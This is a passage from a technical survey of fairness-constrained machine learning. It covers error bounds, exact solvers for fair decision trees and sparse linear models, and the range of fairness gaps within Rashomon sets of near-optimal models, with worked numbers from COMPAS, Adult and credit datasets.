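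If the two error rates may differ by up to δ, the same algebra lowers the bound on overall error to m − (1 − q)·δ. For a subgroup of 20% and a tolerance of 0.05, the simple class has an overall error of at least 0.26.

The accuracy lost to fairness depends on both the floor and how well the class does without a constraint. Suppose the best model in the simple class has an error of 0.30 on the subgroup and 0.12 on the other 80% of people. Its overall error is 0.156, and parity adds at least 14.4 points. If the best model in the rich class has errors of 0.10 and 0.08, its overall error is 0.084, and parity adds at least 1.6 points. But parity would add nothing to the error of a simple class with an error of 0.30 on everybody, because it already does equally badly on both groups.

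The bound also depends on the fairness measure. Than lists demographic parity and equalized odds among the notions that fit the framework, by counting a positive prediction, a false negative or a false positive as the cost. But rejecting everyone reduces positive predictions and false positives to zero, and approving everyone eliminates false negatives. The floor m is then zero, so the inequality imposes no constraint. It does constrain error rates and other costs that no trivial rule can reduce to zero.

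A further theorem covers learning from finite data when a perfect rule exists. For any learning method and any sample of n records, Than constructs a problem with at least 2n small regions outside the subgroup, each with its own arbitrary label. The sample misses at least half of these regions, where the method can only guess, so its expected error outside the subgroup is at least 1/4. R, adjusted to avoid division by very small numbers, is therefore also at least 1/4 in expectation. This bound is a weak result about fairness because perfect parity, R = 1, satisfies it. The construction does show that no method can guarantee low error on every possible problem, and that strict control of a *ratio* of errors can require exponentially more data as the target error shrinks. Real problems have more structure than arbitrary labels, and Than treats how severe these effects are in practice as an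 empirical question.

### What the proofs can settle about a given dataset

An analyst can use the proofs to catch impossible results on any dataset. If someone reports exact error parity and an overall error below the lowest achievable error for a subgroup, the figures contain a mistake.

Neither the definitions nor the proofs establish whether fairness reduces accuracy more in simple models or in complex ones, and both cases occur in the example of the 200 applicants. The table below compares three ways of dividing the applicants into cells, with group-specific rules and lotteries allowed.

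| Cells | Error, no fairness limit | Error at demographic parity | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types separate | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.070 |
| 1.0 and 0.7 merged | 0.180 | 0.293 | 0.113 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 merged | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.036 |

The two simplified versions have the same number of cells, so counting cells would not reveal how differently they affect accuracy. Merging the top types does not reduce accuracy until the lender has to reject some advantaged applicants. It must then choose whom to reject at random from a group that includes the safest borrowers. Merging the middle types immediately lowers accuracy by 4 points. Achieving parity then reduces accuracy little further, because the merged advantaged applicants have a 0.58 chance of success and rejecting them is only slightly worse than approving them.

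Experimental results depend on the data in a similar way. In an experiment that Ferry and colleagues describe, which varied the number of features, the trends depended mainly on how strongly the sensitive attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated. When the sensitive attribute was even moderately correlated with the outcome, using it explicitly made the model much less fair. This is a reason not to read the theorems as advice to add group membership to a model. The improved rules in the proofs use group membership to move disadvantaged applicants forward, but a model trained only for accuracy can use it to move them back.

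The assumptions are also hard to check. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require every type to include members of both groups, but twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million types, most of which will be empty in an ordinary dataset. An analyst can sort people into bands of predicted success and check whether the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises from band to band, but this condition is coarser than the one in the proof. The assumption that group membership adds nothing once the features are known can fail when the records omit something relevant or contain biased outcomes.

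Subgroup floors are hard to determine in practice. The error of the best model found so far is only an upper bound on the floor, and a better search might find a model with lower error. For restricted classes such as small decision trees, an exact solver can find the true minimum on the training data.

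## Exact optimisation of small decision trees

An exact solver proves that its tree is the most accurate one possible for a given depth and fairness tolerance. If tightening either limit lowers accuracy on the training records, the loss is therefore due to the limit and not to a poor search.

The drawback is computing time. In the *Supplementary Material for Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović give a bound of the order F^(2^d − 1) × 2^(2^d) on the number of complete trees of depth d with F yes-or-no features. The first factor counts the ways to choose the questions and the second the ways to label the end points. For 17 features this gives about 79,000 trees at depth 2, 105 billion at depth 3 and 2 × 10²³ at depth 4. Exact methods therefore have to rule out most trees without evaluating them.

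### A tree as a flow of people

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find optimal trees under fairness constraints. Its model, FairOCT, builds on a formulation from *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021), which also describes how to add such constraints.

The analyst fixes a depth and numbers the nodes of a full tree from the top. At depth 2, nodes 1 to 3 can split the data and nodes 4 to 7 are end points. The analyst then adds a source above node 1 and two sinks, "approve" and "reject", with an arc from every node to each sink. Each person in the training data is one unit of flow from the source to a sink, and the sink they reach is the tree's prediction for them.

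All the variables are 0 or 1:

- b(n,f) is 1 if node n asks about feature f.
- p(n) is 1 if node n makes a prediction.
- w(n,c) is 1 if node n predicts class c.
- z(i,m→n) is 1 if person i travels along the arc from m to n.

The constraints make these variables describe a real tree. Each of the upper nodes asks one question, or makes a prediction, or lies below a node that already does. This last option lets the solver prune branches, so the depth is a maximum. A person who enters a node must leave it, either to a child node or to a sink. The left arc out of node n is open only to people who lack the feature that n asks about:

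z(i,n→left) ≤ the sum of b(n,f) over all features f that person i lacks.

A corresponding constraint opens the right-hand arc to people who have the feature. The arc from node n to a sink is open only if n predicts that sink's class.

Suppose node 1 tests whether an applicant has a steady job, node 3 tests for an earlier default, and node 6 assigns the label "approve". An applicant with a steady job and no default travels from the source through nodes 1, 3 and 6 to the "approve" sink. If the records show that this applicant repaid, the objective goes up by one, because the solver maximises the number of people who reach the sink matching their true outcome.

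The objective and all the constraints are linear, so a commercial solver such as Gurobi can handle the problem directly. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which allows a node to split half on one feature and half on another. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its best score is at least as high as that of any real tree. The solver then fixes one variable, first at 0 and then at 1, bounds the score in each case, and repeats the process with other variables. If it already has a tree that classifies 3,010 people correctly and the bound for some branch of the search is 3,000, it can discard that branch.

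Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in their tutorial, *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, that the tightness of the relaxation is often a better predictor of difficulty than the number of variables. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* attributes the slowness of an earlier model for fair trees, which Jo and colleagues call RegOCT, to its loose relaxation. FairOCT's relaxation is tighter, but the problem is still large. A depth-3 flow graph has 45 arcs per training record, so the 4,629 records that Jo and colleagues used from one dataset need more than 208,000 flow variables.

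### Adding the fairness tolerance

A group's approval rate is the flow from its members into the "approve" sink, divided by the size of the group. Demographic parity up to δ is therefore

| approved in group A / size of A − approved in group B / size of B | ≤ δ.

An absolute value is not linear, but |g| ≤ δ is equivalent to the two conditions g ≤ δ and −g ≤ δ. The group sizes are fixed, so both conditions are linear in the flow variables. With 100 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the groups' approval counts may differ by at most five. Four groups form six pairs and need twelve conditions. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the sums include only people with the relevant true outcome.

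Since the solver handles whole decisions, it limits the real gap on the training data, not a smooth substitute like Liu and Vicente's covariance.

With a fairness limit, each person's flow must be exactly one, as the accompanying text describes it. The printed formulation allows a flow of *at most* one, which is harmless when accuracy is the only goal. Under a fairness limit, it would let the solver leave a wrongly approved person out of the flow, which would lose no accuracy and would reduce the approval count for that person's group by one.

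Jo and colleagues used the constraint method to trace the surface of error against gap and depth. They used depths 1, 2 and 3 and raised δ from 0.01 to 0.55 in steps of 0.01, giving 165 problems for each fairness measure and each split of the data.

### What the trees lost in accuracy

The FairOCT experiments used three standard datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants, and the outcome is whether they reoffended within two years, compared by race. Adult covers 30,162 people from a US census database, and the outcome is whether they earned more than $50,000, compared by sex. German covers 1,000 borrowers, and the outcome is good or bad credit, compared between people aged 25 or under and older people. Each dataset was split at random five times into 75% training and 25% test data, and each optimisation problem had a three-hour time limit.

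For comparison, Jo and colleagues used ordinary decision trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. They combined each with three ways of promoting fairness: removing the correlation between the features and the group, searching over a grid of fairness weights, and setting randomised thresholds for each group.

At equal disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on the test data than FairOCT. Because disparity is equal, this difference is the accuracy lost by using a simpler model rather than a fairer one.

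The average also covers only the gaps that both kinds of model reached. On COMPAS, a neural network was about 3 points more accurate than the depth-2 tree, but it had no results at gaps below 0.15, where the tree had several. On Adult and German, no competing method consistently produced gaps below 0.05. The comparison therefore doesn't cover strict fairness limits, so it can't show whether simplicity reduces accuracy more there.

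The missing results are weak evidence that complex models cannot reach small gaps. FairOCT lets the user set a ceiling on the gap, while the rival methods' settings affect it only indirectly. Randomised group thresholds can bring almost any score to parity, so they should have reached small gaps too, but Jo and colleagues report gaps of about 0.6 to 0.9 for that method and do not explain why. Better-tuned complex models could extend the comparison and raise or lower the 4.2-point figure.

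Small gaps are also easy to reach if accuracy does not matter. *Optimal Decision Trees for Nonlinear Metrics* (Demirović and Stuckey, 2020) uses a slightly different version of the COMPAS data, in which 3,711 of 6,907 people belong to the larger class. Predicting that class for everybody would give an accuracy of 0.54 and no gap. FairOCT's accuracy on COMPAS ran from 0.55 to 0.68, so its least accurate trees were hardly better than that.

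Computing time limits how well the effect of tree depth can be measured. On COMPAS, the average solution time was 145 seconds at depth 1, 3,015 at depth 2 and 10,798 at depth 3, just under the 10,800-second limit. On Adult and German, every depth-3 run hit the limit. Trees of all three depths performed similarly, which Jo and colleagues attribute mainly to the unfinished depth-3 runs. These runs therefore give no reliable estimate of how the accuracy lost to fairness changes between depth 2 and depth 3.

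On the Adult dataset, the solver returned poor trees when given the full training set, so Jo and colleagues trained FairOCT on 2,700 rows, while the non-optimising methods used about 22,600. FairOCT's test accuracy was still comparable with that of the other methods, and Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that a small representative sample can be enough.

The comparison with a heuristic for fair trees is cleaner because both methods used the same two groups and the same definition of the gap. The heuristic grows a tree one question at a time, then changes the labels of some end points until the gap is small enough. FairOCT was on average 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate on test data than three versions of the heuristic, and it did better in every experiment. Anyone who traced the frontier with the heuristic alone would have blamed fairness or small size for errors that came from the search.

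RegOCT, which penalises unfairness instead of setting a limit on it, reached about the same accuracy as FairOCT under demographic parity, the only fairness measure RegOCT supports. It took between 15 and 100 times as long as FairOCT at depth 1 and never finished within three hours at depth 2 or 3. Its trees were still good, which suggests that a solver can find a strong tree early and spend most of its time proving that it is optimal.

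### Decision complexity

Jo and colleagues proposed decision complexity to place trees and neural networks on one complexity axis. It is the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case.

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Neural network (100 hidden units) | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
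| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Support vector machine | 3,255 | 10,542 | 454 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

On COMPAS and Adult, a neural network counts as simpler than an ordinary decision tree. On German, the tree counts as simpler, because the network's count grows with the number of features and the tree's grows with the amount of data. Few people would accept the COMPAS ranking as a ranking of interpretability, and neither do Jo and colleagues, who rate how easily a person can work through each model by hand. They give the ordinary tree "medium" and the network "low".

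The counts for trees do not follow the definition, which is part of the problem. A prediction from a depth-2 tree uses three nodes (two questions and one end point), but the table counts all seven. The ordinary COMPAS tree has about 390 end points. If it were balanced, a prediction would need only about nine questions, while the neural network uses all 700 of its connections for every prediction. Applied literally, the definition would give the tree a far lower count than the network.

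The count for nearest neighbours is the number of training records, so the same method becomes more "complex" whenever someone collects more data. Justin and colleagues repeat the definition unchanged in their 2025 tutorial. The measure depends too much on such conventions to serve as an axis for comparing model families, but within small trees it is just the number of nodes.

### Merging the frontiers of subtrees

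A decision tree divides people into separate groups, but a general-purpose solver makes little use of this structure. Once the first question splits the applicants into two groups, the mistakes in one group do not depend on the questions asked in the other. Dynamic programming therefore solves each group separately, adds up the mistakes, and stores each answer in case the same group comes up again.

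When error is the only objective, each side of a split needs only its best subtree. Demirović and Stuckey have two objectives, false positives and false negatives, so they keep a whole frontier of subtrees for each side. At an end point with five people who would repay and two who would default, approving everyone gives (2,0) and rejecting everyone gives (0,5).

For a given question, the algorithm adds every pair on the left frontier to every pair on the right. Suppose the left frontier is {(2,1), (3,0)} and the right one is {(1,2), (2,0)}. The four sums are (3,3), (4,1), (4,2) and (5,0). The pair (4,1) dominates (4,2), which leaves (3,3), (4,1) and (5,0). The algorithm repeats this for every possible question, pools the results and again removes the dominated pairs. Discarding a pair is safe because it would stay dominated whatever the algorithm later added to it.

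Keeping frontiers takes more computation than keeping single numbers. For trees of depth 4, the frontier had between 7 and 1,408 points across the 13 datasets for which Demirović and Stuckey list sizes. On a bank's marketing data with 4,521 records, tuning trees of up to depth 4 took 1 second for accuracy alone and 2,262 seconds with full frontiers. They also point out that the analyst can compute a separate frontier for each tree size, which a three-way frontier requires.

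### Why fairness needs signed counts

The fairness gap does not add up in this way, because imbalances in different parts of a tree can cancel. Take two groups, A and B, of 100 people each, and define a subtree's imbalance as the share of all of group A that it approves minus the share of all of group B. Suppose the left subtree can either make 20 errors with an imbalance of +0.02 or make 21 errors with an imbalance of +0.10. If the right subtree has an imbalance of −0.10, the whole tree has a gap of 0.08 with the first option and zero with the second. An algorithm that discarded the second option for having more errors and a larger imbalance would miss the tree with no gap.

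Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, solve this with an algorithm called DPF. It stores the signed imbalance of each subtree and also works out the lowest and highest imbalance that the rest of the tree could contribute. One subtree can replace another only if it makes no more errors and its largest possible final gap is no greater than the other's smallest possible one. (If the two imbalances are identical, comparing the errors is enough.)

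If the rest of the tree in the example can add only between −0.03 and +0.02 to the gap, the final gap is at most 0.04 with the 20-error subtree and at least 0.07 with the 21-error subtree. DPF can therefore drop the 21-error subtree, which is worse on both errors and fairness. At a tolerance of 0.05, DPF could drop that subtree even if it made fewer errors than the other, because the final gap would always exceed the tolerance.

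A more general algorithm, STreeD, avoids the cancellation by rewriting the constraint. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, keep two running totals. One is the share of group A approved plus the share of group B rejected. For the whole tree it equals

P(Ŷ=1 | A) + 1 − P(Ŷ=1 | B) = 1 + the signed gap.

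The other total swaps the groups, and parity up to δ means that neither total may exceed 1 + δ. For the bank with approval rates of 62% and 44%, the totals are 0.62 + 0.56 = 1.18 and 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, so the gap is 0.18. Every end point adds zero or a positive amount to both totals, so once either total for a subtree exceeds 1 + δ, the algorithm can safely discard that subtree. Requiring parity within every subtree would not be safe, because an unbalanced subtree can still be part of a fair tree.

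DPF is much faster than FairOCT. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, with a 1% limit on the gap and one hour per run, DPF found optimal depth-2 trees within a second on all 12 datasets. FairOCT solved four of the 12 on the same computer. DPF solved every dataset at depth 3 within a minute, including one with 284,556 records, and eight of the 12 at depth 4. STreeD, tested on the same task up to depth 3, came close to DPF's speed and can also handle equal opportunity.

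DPF can also return the complete frontier of error and gap without stepping through values of δ. For depth-2 trees on COMPAS, it found all 29 points in 0.12 seconds. At the average time Jo and colleagues report, solving FairOCT for 55 tolerances on one split of COMPAS would take about 46 hours. For depth-4 trees on COMPAS, DPF took 1,659 seconds to find the frontier, compared with 9 seconds to find a single tree with δ at 1%. On Adult, it did not finish the depth-4 frontier within an hour.

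Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate trees in these runs had gaps of 18% on Adult, 16% on COMPAS and 14% on a Dutch census. On seven other datasets the gap was between 1% and 6%. A constraint can add error only if its tolerance is tighter than the gap of the unconstrained optimum, so a tolerance of 7%, for example, adds none to the trees for those seven. The gaps are small partly because some small trees barely distinguish between people. Van der Linden and colleagues left out two further datasets because the best depth-3 tree gave nearly everybody the same prediction.

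DPF compares only two groups, and its published version covers only demographic parity. FairOCT accepts any number of groups and also handles parity among people with similar records, such as the same number of earlier crimes. Dynamic programming, which DPF uses, also slows down sharply as the number of features grows.

All of these methods turn numerical features into yes-or-no questions beforehand. If the only available question about age is whether someone is over 25, the resulting tree is optimal only among trees that split age at 25, and a tree that splits it at 40 might be better. The dissertation *Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, 2026) develops methods that work directly with the numerical values and run 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones. It also finds that optimal trees clearly outperform greedily grown ones when both size and accuracy are considered, and it refutes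 the common claim that they are more prone to overfitting. Mixed-integer methods, it reports, often fail beyond a few hundred records and shallow depths.

### Sparse linear models and intersecting groups

Mixed-integer optimisation has worked better for linear models. The usual formulation gives each coefficient θ a binary variable z and requires −Mz ≤ θ ≤ Mz for some large number M. When z is 0, θ must also be 0, so the analyst can limit or penalise the number of nonzero coefficients.

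Justin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with crime data covering 1,993 US cities, with 100 features. Ordinary regression on all the features explains 84% of the variation. The lasso, a standard method that penalises the total size of the coefficients, explains 25% when tuned to keep four features. A model found by exact search explains 81% with four features. The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but an analyst who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy a simpler model loses.

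Over about a decade, the largest sparse regressions that researchers could solve exactly grew from dozens of features to hundreds of thousands. For logistic regression, which predicts classes, the limit is still in the hundreds. The fastest methods for ordinary regression also assume that the coefficients have no further constraints, such as a fairness tolerance. This progress therefore does not carry over directly to the three-way frontier of accuracy, fairness and complexity.

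Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, train linear classifiers under a fairness limit that covers combinations of attributes, such as white women over 60. A classifier can have parity between men and women and between age groups and still be biased against young women. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. One of their five US census datasets has 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible subgroups, too many to write a constraint for each.

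The solver adds fairness constraints only when needed. It finds a candidate classifier, and a second optimisation searches for the subgroup that the candidate treats worst. If that subgroup's unfairness is above the limit, the solver adds a constraint for it and continues. In the experiments, it never needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups.

Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap in false positive rates by its share of the data:

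P(S, Y=0) × |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | S, Y=0)| ≤ γ,

where S is the subgroup and γ was 0.01 on four datasets and 0.005 on the fifth. The weighting keeps tiny subgroups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the result. It also means that a small subgroup can meet the limit while faring badly. If people with a negative outcome in some subgroup make up 2% of the data and have a false positive rate of 60%, against 20% overall, the measure is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, which is within the limit.

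Němeček and colleagues trained on 10,000 people per dataset, with four hours for each model. Accuracy was modestly lower than that of an unconstrained linear model, and on some datasets almost the same. The classifiers kept to the limit almost exactly on the training data and exceeded it slightly on new data, mostly by less than half.

Němeček and colleagues then added a penalty on the share of non-zero coefficients. On average, it set 54% of the coefficients to zero, compared with almost none before. When they defined subgroups more broadly, through linear rules on the protected attributes, it set 76% to zero. Accuracy was mostly comparable with that of the denser models, and unfairness on new data often fell under the broader definition. In these data, linear models under a fairness limit could therefore be made much simpler with little loss of accuracy. They tried only one weight for the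 penalty, so they did not show how error changes as the number of coefficients shrinks further.

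## The range of fairness among near-optimal models

An analyst with an exact solver can also accept a small loss of accuracy, limit the model's size, and find the smallest and largest fairness gaps among the remaining models. The Rashomon set of a model class contains every model in the class whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

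Among the nine invented decision trees, the lowest error is 0.22. If the analyst accepts an error of up to 0.27, the eligible trees with at most 15 nodes have fairness gaps from 0.02 to 0.16. With at most 7 nodes, the gaps range from 0.05 to 0.14, and no 3-node tree meets the error limit.

The lower end of such a range gives the same information as part of the frontier. A smallest gap of 0.05 at 7 nodes means that any 7-node tree with a smaller gap has an error above 0.27. The upper end may not appear on a frontier, because other models may dominate the models at that end. It shows how unfair a model can be while matching the others on accuracy, which is the risk a developer takes by choosing on accuracy alone.

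These ranges can be wide because near-optimal models can make different mistakes. Two classifiers disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can be as large as the sum of their errors. Classifiers with errors of 0.25 and 0.26 can disagree about up to 51% of people. Fairness can change with much less disagreement. With two groups of equal size, changing 5% of all predictions can move the demographic parity gap by 10 points. The error stays the same if half of the changes correct a mistake and half introduce one.

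### Searching for the two ends

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, find the ends of the range without listing the models in between. They first compute the lowest error in the model class, with no limit on size. They then solve

minimise g(h) subject to error(h) ≤ L and size(h) ≤ k,

where g(h) is the signed gap, the first group's rate minus the second's, and L is the largest acceptable error. Maximising g(h) under the same limits gives the other end.

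If both ends of the range are positive or both are negative, every acceptable model treats the same group worse. If the range includes zero, some models favour one group and some favour the other, although a finite class may not contain a model with a gap of exactly zero. Randomising between one model from each side can still bring the expected gap to zero without exceeding the error limit.

Langlade and colleagues apply the method to two kinds of model. A scoring system adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. One of their examples predicts whether a credit card client will default. It gives 5 points each for a late payment in the latest month and in the month before, and 2 points each for a late payment several months earlier, a high payment in that same month, a university education and being female. It predicts default if the total is above 10. A university-educated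 man who paid late in the latest and earliest of these months scores 9, and a woman with the same record scores 11, so the model predicts default only for her.

Langlade and colleagues adapt an existing mixed-integer program to find optimal scoring systems. The program has a variable for each person that equals 1 if the model misclassifies them, and the new version derives each prediction from that variable and the recorded outcome. When the objective is to minimise errors, the program needs only one constraint per person, which forces the variable to 1 if the model is wrong. When the objective is the fairness gap, a solver could improve the objective value by marking correct predictions as mistakes, so they add a second constraint that forces the variable to 0 if the model is right.

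The other kind of model is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can rejoin. Here, each node tests a weighted sum of the features, so a single node is at least as expressive as a whole scoring system. Each diagram has at most 12 such nodes.

### What the tolerance allows

The error limit lies between the best error in the class and the error of a rule that always predicts the majority class:

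L = (1 − p) × best error + p × majority-class error.

Suppose these errors are 0.15 and 0.25. A "20%" tolerance then allows an error of 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17, two percentage points above the best, and a "1%" tolerance allows 0.151.

Other researchers define the same percentages differently. If the best error is 0.15, a "10%" tolerance allows errors up to 0.160 under the definition used here, 0.165 if it means a tenth more error than the best, and 0.25 if it means ten percentage points. The last limit admits the majority-class rule, which has no fairness gap and no predictive value.

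Langlade and colleagues measure the tolerance from the best model of any size, so the accuracy a small model loses because of its size may use up most of that tolerance. This is why no 3-node tree qualifies in the nine-tree example. If the five-point tolerance were measured from the best 3-node tree instead, both 3-node trees would qualify, with gaps of 0.02 and 0.10. A narrow range of fairness among small models therefore reflects the accuracy lost to simplicity as well as any conflict between simplicity and fairness.

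### How the size limit changes the range

The experiments use the Adult income data, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and Default of Credit Card Clients, which covers 29,986 people in Taiwan. Langlade and colleagues drew five training samples of 500 records from each dataset, each time keeping the rest for testing. They kept the samples small so that the solver could prove its answers optimal. Each run had a one-hour limit, and they restarted unfinished runs from solutions to stricter versions of the same problem. Every run finished after at most five restarts.

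On COMPAS, scoring systems within the 1% tolerance needed at least 14 non-zero coefficients. The 20% tolerance allowed systems with only 5, but the smallest demographic parity gap among them was 18.7 points. All of these systems predicted reoffending more often for African-American defendants than for everyone else.

For the credit data, the table gives the average lowest and highest signed gaps. A negative value means the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

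| Tolerance | Scoring system, up to 15 coefficients | Scoring system, up to 9 coefficients | Decision diagram, up to 7 nodes | Decision diagram, up to 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.160 to 0.059 | no such model | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.272 to 0.181 |
| 5% | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.273 to 0.197 |
| 10% | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.310 to 0.229 | −0.292 to 0.202 |
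| 20% | −0.236 to 0.137 | −0.176 to 0.053 | −0.330 to 0.244 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

At the 10% tolerance, cutting the scoring systems from 15 coefficients to 9 removes about two thirds of the range, while cutting the diagrams from 7 nodes to 4 removes less than a tenth. Tightening either limit can only narrow the ranges, so the amount of narrowing is the informative result.

The diagrams have wider ranges even though the best diagram is at least as accurate as the best scoring system, which makes their error limit at least as strict. But they are larger than "4 nodes" suggests, since four weighted sums of 21 features can involve 84 weights. Langlade and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are harder to understand. With that many weights and only 500 records, a diagram can also change individual predictions by fitting noise, which probably accounts for part of the wide range.

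The range of fairness also depends on the fairness measure. On the Adult data, every scoring system in the 20% set with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, but some of them had a higher true positive rate for women. According to Langlade and colleagues, this is because equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, depends on the recorded outcomes and therefore conflicts less with accuracy.

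### Is discrimination "certifiably inevitable"?

The range for 9 coefficients at the 10% tolerance lies entirely below zero. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" in scoring systems that meet these limits, and suggest that such findings could serve as legal arguments.

Their own figures contradict this. The solver proves the highest possible gap for one sample of 500 people at a time, and −0.009 is the mean of five such results, with a standard deviation of 0.108. If none of the five were above zero, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.02, with one result at −0.045 and the rest at zero. At least one must therefore have been positive, which means that in that sample some scoring system within both limits predicted default less often for women than for men. The same argument applies at the 5% tolerance.

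A gap of 0.9 points would be too small to interpret anyway. If a model predicts default for 15% of people, its gap measured on 250 men and 250 women has a standard error of about 3 points, even before accounting for the search for the most extreme model.

The bound also applies only to the chosen model class. On the same credit samples, four-node diagrams within the 1% tolerance had both positive and negative gaps, as did scoring systems with 15 coefficients. On COMPAS, the 18.7-point finding is much further from zero, yet four-node diagrams within the 1% tolerance reached −0.10, predicting reoffending less often for African-American defendants. The solver can certify only that no scoring system of a given size, with coefficients from a fixed list, has a smaller gap on a given set of records.

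All of these ranges describe training records and may not hold for new people. Langlade and colleagues give both training and test accuracy for only one scoring system, the example with points for being female. Its accuracy was 0.842 in training and 0.80 on test data. This drop of four points is twice what a 20% tolerance allowed in the example above, so models that are equally good on 500 training records may not be equally good in use. Their gaps can also shift, especially at the ends of a range, where the solver has picked the models with the most extreme gaps in that sample.

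### Listing every good model

If the model class is small enough, researchers can list the whole Rashomon set to find out how common fair models are within it. A search for only the least and most fair models does not show this.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds all near-optimal short rule lists, which are chains of "if … then … else" rules. Each list had at most three rules, including the final default, with conditions chosen from 64 candidates. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and discards a partial list once the mistakes from its existing rules exceed the error limit. On 6,489 COMPAS records, it found all 23,354 lists within 15 percentage points of the best error in about 18 minutes. An earlier method had found 40 after 100 minutes.

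The best rule list had an error of about 35%. Among lists within one percentage point of that error, the smallest demographic parity gap between racial groups was about 0.10, and within seven points it was 0.02. A low gap is no longer informative once the tolerance reaches ten points, because that admits the rule that predicts "no" for everyone, which has no gap. The number of lists also doubles between nine and ten points, from 5,679 to 11,446. The gaps formed a few clusters instead of spreading evenly, so a slightly different tolerance could admit or exclude a whole family of similar lists.

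Lists with similar accuracy made different predictions for many people. Two of the lists had accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9% and parity gaps of 0.083 and 0.052, but their predictions differed for 32.5% of the people. For 29% of defendants, at least one list with an error rate within one percentage point of the lowest made a different prediction from the best list.

Decision trees are far more numerous, with more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth 4 or less on only 10 yes-or-no features. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm that lists all the near-optimal ones. For each unfinished tree, TreeFARMS calculates how well it would do if its undecided parts made only unavoidable mistakes, which occur when people with identical features have different outcomes. If the tree would still miss the threshold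 for near-optimality, the algorithm discards it along with every tree that could grow from it.

TreeFARMS also saves memory by storing subtrees with the same score together. There are only roughly as many distinct scores as training records, while there can be far more trees. On COMPAS, one choice of settings gave 10¹² trees, too many to store one by one, but an analyst can still sample randomly from the compressed form.

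The score is the error plus a penalty λ for each end point, and the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best-scoring tree has an error of 0.20 and 4 end points, for a score of 0.24. A 5% tolerance admits scores up to 0.252, so the error can be at most 0.222 for a tree with 3 end points and 0.172 for a tree with 8. A tree with 8 end points and an error of 0.18 is left out even though it is more accurate than the best-scoring tree. An analyst who draws a three-way frontier from such a set could therefore miss large, accurate trees unless λ is very small.

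The right tolerance is also hard to guess in advance. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025), a tolerance of 16% was needed to yield 10 trees on one dataset, while 13% yielded a million on another. Their SORTD algorithm produces trees in order of score, so the analyst can stop at any number and know that no better tree is missing.

SORTD keeps the order by combining sorted lists from the two sides of each question. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left contribute 0.10 and 0.40, and those on the right 0.10 and 0.32. Leaving the size penalty aside, the best combination scores 0.20. The next best must be one step down one of the lists, which gives 0.42 or 0.50. SORTD outputs the combination that scores 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. In one set of tests, SORTD was on average 95 times as fast as TreeFARMS at depth 4 and 33 times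 as fast at depth 5. These ratios understate the difference, because runs that TreeFARMS did not finish count as 300 seconds.

Arslan and colleagues computed the equal opportunity gap for the ten million best-scoring trees of depth 4 or less on three datasets. On Adult, every tree had a gap of at least 2 points. On a bank's marketing data, at least one tree had no gap. On COMPAS, the smallest gap was 2.5 points, and a tree with that gap was only half a point less accurate than one with a gap of 7 points.

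The 2-point minimum on Adult applies only to the trees SORTD lists. By default, SORTD gives each end point its majority label, but a fairness-constrained search may choose the minority label to close a gap, so a fairer tree of similar accuracy may exist outside the list. Many of the ten million listed trees may also differ only in redundant questions, so they may produce fewer than ten million different sets of predictions.

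Listing trees can still compete with a direct search for a fair one. To find a depth-3 tree with a gap of at most 1 point, SORTD generated trees in batches of 100,000 until one met the limit. On German credit data, this took 3 seconds, compared with 32 for STreeD, which handles the constraint directly. On Dutch census data, SORTD took 79 seconds and STreeD took 9. The two methods solved slightly different problems, because only SORTD penalised tree size.

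### Sampling without a model class

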